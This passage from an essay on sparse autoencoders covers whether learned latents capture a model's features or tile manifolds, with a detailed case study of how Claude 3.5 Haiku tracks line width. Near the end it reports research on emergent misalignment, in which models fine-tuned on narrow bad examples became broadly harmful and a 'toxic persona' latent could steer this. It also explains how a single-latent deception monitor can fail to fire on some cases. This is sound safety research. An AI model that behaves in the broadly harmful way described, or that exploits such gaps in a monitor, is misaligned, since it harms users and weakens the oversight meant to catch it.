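Even so, a high score is poor evidence that a dictionary contains a model's true features when a partly random SAE can score nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores and leave open whether SAEs can find real features.

SAEs trained from different random starts are less likely to agree by accident. If two latents had to stay near different random directions, and training pulled both as far as possible toward the same feature, their similarity would be only about 0.36, well below 0.7. The matches between these SAEs therefore show that training found some of the same structure in the activations, although that structure may still include molecules.

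### Does a circle fit the theory?

Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds are compatible with atoms, because atoms whose strengths are correlated can together trace a curve. They gave the Gemini model all 366 dates in the form "January 1" and selected twelve month-related latents from their widest SAE. They recovered a manifold of dates from the activations of these latents alone, without using their decoder directions. They did the same for 374 colors with eight color latents.

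This shows that a few latents can contain the shape of a manifold. But an SAE that tiles a circle with overlapping latents would give the same result, so the experiment doesn't show whether the latents are atoms or tiles. The researchers also chose the latents after exploring the data.

The latents that SAEs learn for weekdays in GPT-2 look rather like tiles that get smaller as the SAE gets larger. In the comments on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, one of the authors reports that the SAE with 768 latents has a single weekday latent, close to the average of the single-day latents in the SAE with 49,152. The larger SAE also has latents that each fire on several days.

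The theorems' conditions rule out a complete circle centered on the origin. Suppose a dictionary could reconstruct both a point x and its opposite, −x, with at most K active latents each. Adding the two reconstructions would give zero as a sum of at most 2K directions with positive strengths, which is impossible if any 2K directions are linearly independent. The four-latent solution for a circle violates this independence condition because it uses opposite directions.

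The weekday and month circles in real models are closer to cones, and a cone can satisfy the independence condition. Suppose the cone's points have the form s × (1, cos θ, sin θ). Three latents along (1, 2, 0), (1, −1, √3) and (1, −1, −√3) form a triangle around the circle, so positive mixtures of them can produce every point exactly. But rotating the triangle by any angle gives three different latents that work just as well.

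The uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of weekday latents over another. It requires each atom to occur without the others, but at least two of the three latents are active at every point on the cone. Treating the weekdays as seven separate atoms doesn't help if they all lie in these three dimensions, since any four directions in three dimensions are linearly dependent.

### One list of directions or one set of subspaces?

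The three latents on the cone can rotate and still span the same three-dimensional space. A model could therefore have a unique set of subspaces without a unique list of directions. For an ordinary feature like "this text is in French", the subspace is a line, so a unique subspace is the same as a unique direction. For the weekdays, two SAEs could have quite different latents that span the same subspace.

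The proof of uniqueness first matches the spaces spanned by groups of atoms, then finds single atoms by intersecting those spaces. If some directions always occur together, the same steps would presumably identify only the subspace those directions span. Peng and colleagues don't prove this case.

There is already some evidence about subspaces. Engels and colleagues found a weekday plane in Mistral by grouping SAE latents, and it worked almost as well as one they fitted directly. But the random initialization partly determined whether Jerpelea and Ananthram's block-sparse dictionaries split a shape, so training doesn't reliably find the same subspaces even when the right ones are known.

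Korznikov and colleagues considered whether SAEs might represent features with groups of latents rather than single ones. When they used the five most informative latents to detect a concept, trained SAEs still beat the best partly random version by only 3–8%. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea, but the test is indirect because they chose the five latents for how well they predicted a label, and latents can predict a label without spanning the feature's subspace.

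A unique set of subspaces would also require a rule for deciding whether a subspace holds one feature or several. If a model used a day circle and a month circle only in fixed combinations, researchers might be unable to tell from its activations whether it had two planes or one larger space. The irreducibility test of Engels and colleagues is one such rule, but it depends on the statistics of text, so the same model could appear to have different features when tested on different texts.

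## What changes when you interpret a model?

Researchers usually have to interpret a model without knowing whether its latents are atoms, mixtures or pieces of a manifold. How much this matters depends on their goal. In the most detailed example, Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line of text, and described the computation both with latents and with curves.

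### When to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model trained on them learns to predict where each line will end. Unlike a person, the model can't see the right margin and gets only a list of tokens, without their lengths.

In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, each line of text holds at most 50 characters. The current line is "element with atomic number 50, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, so the right prediction is "tin". If the atomic number is 13 instead, the next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51, so the right prediction is a line break.

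The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers of a model at once. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the latents active on one prompt and how strongly each excites or inhibits the others. On the aluminum prompt, the graph showed these steps:

1. Latents for the lengths of single tokens activate latents for the number of characters in the current line. On "called", two of these are active, one that fires at about 35–55 characters and one that fires at about 45–65.
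2. Other latents represent the width of the previous line.
3. Together, the latents for character count and line width activate latents for how close the line is to its limit.
4. These combine with a latent for saying "aluminum" to activate a latent that fires when the next word won't fit. It makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

To find the rest of the character-count latents, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured how each latent's activity changed along the line. The activity of ten latents rose and fell smoothly, each over its own range of character counts. These ranges overlapped, so two latents were active together for most counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

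### The same computation as curves

Overlap between the ranges of two latents suggests that there are positions between them, so the researchers looked for a curve. They averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three dimensions, and six principal components explained 95% of the variation among them. The representation of character count therefore has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a subspace dimension of about 6.

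The ten latents alone reproduce almost the same curve, with slight kinks near their decoder directions. They tile the curve, but with nowhere near the tenfold redundancy that Bhalla and colleagues describe.

Haiku uses this subspace to break lines. Removing it greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 characters in the aluminum prompt with the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions affected whether Haiku broke the line.

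The curve also explains how the model compares the character count with the line width. The model makes this comparison with attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Here the query contains the current count i, and the key at the previous line break contains the line width k.

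If the model stored both as plain numbers along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. That rises steadily as the line gets longer, without a peak near the limit. Now suppose that each number is an angle on a circle, and the head rotates the count forward by a few characters, ε. The dot product is then

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

where ω is the angle per character. It is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves, which they call "twisting" one curve to line it up with the other.

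A single circle doesn't separate nearby positions sharply, which is one reason for the additional dimensions. This table compares one circle that turns once over 150 characters with an equal mixture of three circles that turn once, twice and three times over the same 150 characters. The three circles together take up six dimensions.

| Characters away from the peak | Score with one circle | Score with three circles |
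|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.08 |

The real curve isn't exactly a mixture of circles, but waves like these explain at most 10% less of its variation than the same number of principal components.

One attention head can't reliably tell how many characters are left on the line, because it can respond almost identically with 5 left and with 17. Haiku combines several heads with different offsets, and their combined output gives a clear position on a new curve that represents the number of characters remaining. The model stores this number at nearly right angles to the length of the next word, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

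### Two descriptions of one variable

Latents can describe the same attention head. In the first attribution graph that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the head's most important pair was a latent for a previous line of 40–60 characters and a latent for a current count of 35–50. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention in general through such pairs. If ten latents cover each variable, there are 100 pairs to consider for one head, and listing them doesn't make it obvious that they all follow one rule. Describing the head as a rotation expresses that rule once, and it also helped the researchers correctly predict that they would find more heads of the same kind.

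Gurnee and colleagues call the two descriptions dual. A position on the curve specifies the count, and so do the ten latents' activities, apart from reconstruction error. They consider both descriptions true, but they find the one with latents needlessly complicated when a simpler structure exists, and they call this extra complexity a "complexity tax".

But they needed the latents to find the curve. They first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress because they didn't know which variables to look for. With their early probes, they looked for a mixture of the current position and the line width, but the model stores the two separately. For the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as choosing "aluminum", they never found a geometric description and relied on latents throughout.

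Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, and they conclude that wider dictionaries don't tile this manifold ever more finely. Noise may be part of the reason. Probes could recover the count only to within about five characters, so there would be little gain from much narrower ranges. There was still some splitting of another kind. Three latents covered roughly the same range of 20–45 characters, but one fired at every line width, one fired more on wide lines and one fired more at positions close to the limit.

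### The same curve in other models

Haiku's weights aren't public, but T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several families of open models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, latents from public SAEs peak at positions throughout the line, and the subspace they span nearly reproduces the curve.

In text wrapped at 150 characters, the curve in Llama completes a full turn about once every 155 characters. This is weak evidence that the model uses a circle of that size, because the principal components of any smoothly changing sequence tend to look like waves about as long as the sequence.

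Interventions are better evidence. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B missed the right place for a line break by 13.5 characters on average. Removing the three dimensions that contain the curve made the error much larger, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained a small add-on that brought the model's activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where to break lines. The error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

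But the helix can't explain most of this improvement. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Ordinary training also gave the best results while barely changing the helix. The model uses the helix, but a cleaner helix isn't enough to produce better line breaks.

The mechanism also extends beyond line breaks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 70B writes a sentence of a requested length. Three attention heads in one layer respond more strongly as the end of the sentence approaches. Their keys and queries lie on aligned curves like those in Haiku, and the model uses the same heads for other tasks, such as formatting plain-text tables. The researchers could recognize the mechanism in Llama without matching any latents between the two models.

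### Labels based on examples

Before testing latents on text of known width, Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens that were "vaguely about newlines" and couldn't tell them apart by reading examples. A latent that activates 35–55 characters into a line may do so on texts that share no subject or wording, and their common position is hard to notice in a list of excerpts. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of position latents often sounded plausible but missed what the latents track.

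A label can also be wrong about whether a latent reflects the input or the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a 2025 paper on grouping latents, describes a latent that fired most strongly on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. Its behavior across related prompts suggested that it makes the model output "capital" next.

A label for one latent is often good enough for a rough topic, such as Arabic script, if the researcher only wants to know where to look. To test whether a latent represents a whole concept, the researcher can write texts that differ in one property and plot the latent's activity against that property. If the activity rises and falls within a narrow range, the next step is to look for latents that cover the rest. Grouping latents that fire together should work well for the character count, because neighboring ranges overlap.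 Ranges that barely overlap would need the Ising model.

### Steering with one latent

To steer a model, researchers often add a latent's decoder direction to the activation and see how the output changes. If a feature's values lie on a curve, this can produce the wrong value. Suppose an activation represents Monday, at (1, 0) on the weekday circle, and we add a latent that points at Wednesday, (−0.22, 0.97). The result is (0.78, 0.97), which points at Tuesday and has 1.25 times the normal strength. Adding three times as much of the latent leaves the activation 19 degrees short of Wednesday, with nearly three times the normal strength.

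Subtracting Monday before adding Wednesday gives exactly the right point. Gurnee and colleagues changed the character count in the same way, subtracting the average for the old count and adding the average for the new one.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single latents is often ineffective or unreliable because it leaves the manifold. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved routes between averages, not the effect of adding a single latent. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) made a similar comparison and also found that straight routes pushed the model's predictions away from the intended distribution.

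Steering with more latents doesn't necessarily work better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual method, which ranks latents individually and takes the best, can include some whose harm outweighs the benefit of the others. This method can also overlook low-ranked latents that resemble the useful ones, so the paper proposes selecting those too.

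Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that earlier methods for steering along a curve need labeled averages and a known order, such as the days of the week. Their method learns the geometry without labeled averages. It reliably produced the target answer on four arithmetic tasks, but its routes were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

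A single latent can be enough when the goal is to increase or decrease a general behavior rather than reach a particular value. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that became broadly harmful after further training on narrow sets of bad examples. Adding one of ten latents could make GPT-4o behave this way, and subtracting it could make the harmful models behave better. But since ten latents had these effects, none of them is likely to be the model's only feature for misbehavior. When the goal is a particular value, the best check is to move the activation through several values in order and see whether the output changes to match.

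### Detectors with gaps

A monitor for deception or dangerous requests might rely on one general latent. This is risky because absorption can keep that latent from firing on some cases, just as the latent for words that start with S failed to fire on "short". The line-breaking study found a similar gap in Haiku, where some common tokens activate none of the latents for short, medium and long tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that latents for those particular tokens have partly absorbed the information about length.

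How much a gap matters depends on the task. In the study of harmful models, the change in the "toxic persona" latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. That test compares whole models, so missing a few texts presumably makes little difference. But a monitor that has to catch a single dangerous message fails if the latent misses that message.

If a researcher has labeled examples of the concept, the natural check is to compare the latent with a supervised probe. Cases that the probe catches and the latent misses show the latent's gaps, and the researcher can add other latents that fire on those cases to the detector. The researcher can also look in SAEs of other widths for a general latent, which may not have the same exceptions.

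A probe reveals less about how a model stores a concept than about whether the concept is present. A linear probe on Haiku predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the model stores the count on a curve in six dimensions. Someone who relied on the probe alone would have misunderstood how the model represents the count.

### One variable, many nodes

In an attribution graph, each active latent is a separate node, so one variable can appear as several nodes, each with its own connections. Researchers therefore combine related nodes into a "supernode". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph.

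Patel and colleagues used a language model to group the latents in Gemma 2 2B into supernodes based on their descriptions, at a cost of between 3 and 61 cents per graph. They tested the method on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, for which Gemma first has to identify Texas. It found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts. Switching that supernode off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the correct answer more likely.

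A supernode with one label is enough for a step like "Texas", and even one latent might be, because the next step depends mainly on which state it is. For a character count, the next step depends on the value. A supernode labeled "position in the line" wouldn't show whether the line has 42 characters or 48, which decides whether "tin" fits. Patel and colleagues found a similar problem in arithmetic, where their labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

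Other methods, such as *ADAG* (2026), group latents by what activates them and what they affect across several contexts. This keeps latents with opposite effects apart. But latents for character counts of 20 and 100 are active at different points in a line and can have different effects, so this kind of grouping might separate them even though they belong to one curve.

Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring latents, notes that an attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the circuit. It still needs to be tested with interventions. For a variable with many values, the most informative test is to change the value. If a group of nodes represents the character count, changing that count from 42 to 30 should remove the line break before "aluminum".

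### Counting concepts

An SAE might have 500 latents for deception and 50 for honesty, but that wouldn't show that the model represents deception in ten times as much detail. For example, Haiku stores the character count, a single variable, on a curve that occupies about six dimensions, and the dictionary covers that curve with ten main latents. The researchers used 150 values of the count, which the model distinguishes only to within about five characters, and none of these numbers is the correct number of concepts.

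The subspace dimension depends less directly on the choice of dictionary, but it doesn't measure how much a model has learned about line length either. In Llama 3.1 8B, three components explained about 97% of the variation among the averages, while in Haiku six explained 95%. The difference may reflect how sharply each model separates nearby counts, or which layer the researchers examined.

Counting latents can still be useful for learning about the dictionary. If an SAE has no latent for a London borough, someone who relies on its latents will probably miss that borough. To learn about the model, researchers can repeat the count at several widths and check whether the additional latents help predict anything new. They can also use a probe to test directly how finely the model distinguishes values of a known variable.

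### Should geometric objects replace directions?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpretability should treat curves, surfaces and subspaces, rather than single directions, as its basic units. When an SAE spreads a manifold across many latents, a person who inspects them one at a time may find no meaning or a false one. Until dictionaries built for geometric objects exist, they consider SAEs with grouping the best tool available.

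There is reason to keep using SAEs even if models have no true feature basis. A latent can reveal a variable that nobody thought to look for, even if it covers only part of that variable, and researchers can then study the variable by other means. The line-breaking study did this. The "toxic persona" latent was useful for detection and steering even though no one had shown that it was indivisible.

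The two views disagree mainly about how much of a model has a simple geometric description. Character counts, weekdays and temperatures are favorable cases, because researchers know the order of the values and can write text for each one. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the approach takes a lot of work even in these cases, and becomes difficult when nobody knows how to parametrize the concept. Todd and colleagues' copying experiment shows that an accurate curve can leave out much of what determines the model's performance.

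Deception has no agreed scale and no list of values to average over, so a researcher looking for a manifold of deception would probably still have to start with latents and would need a way to tell which ones belong together.
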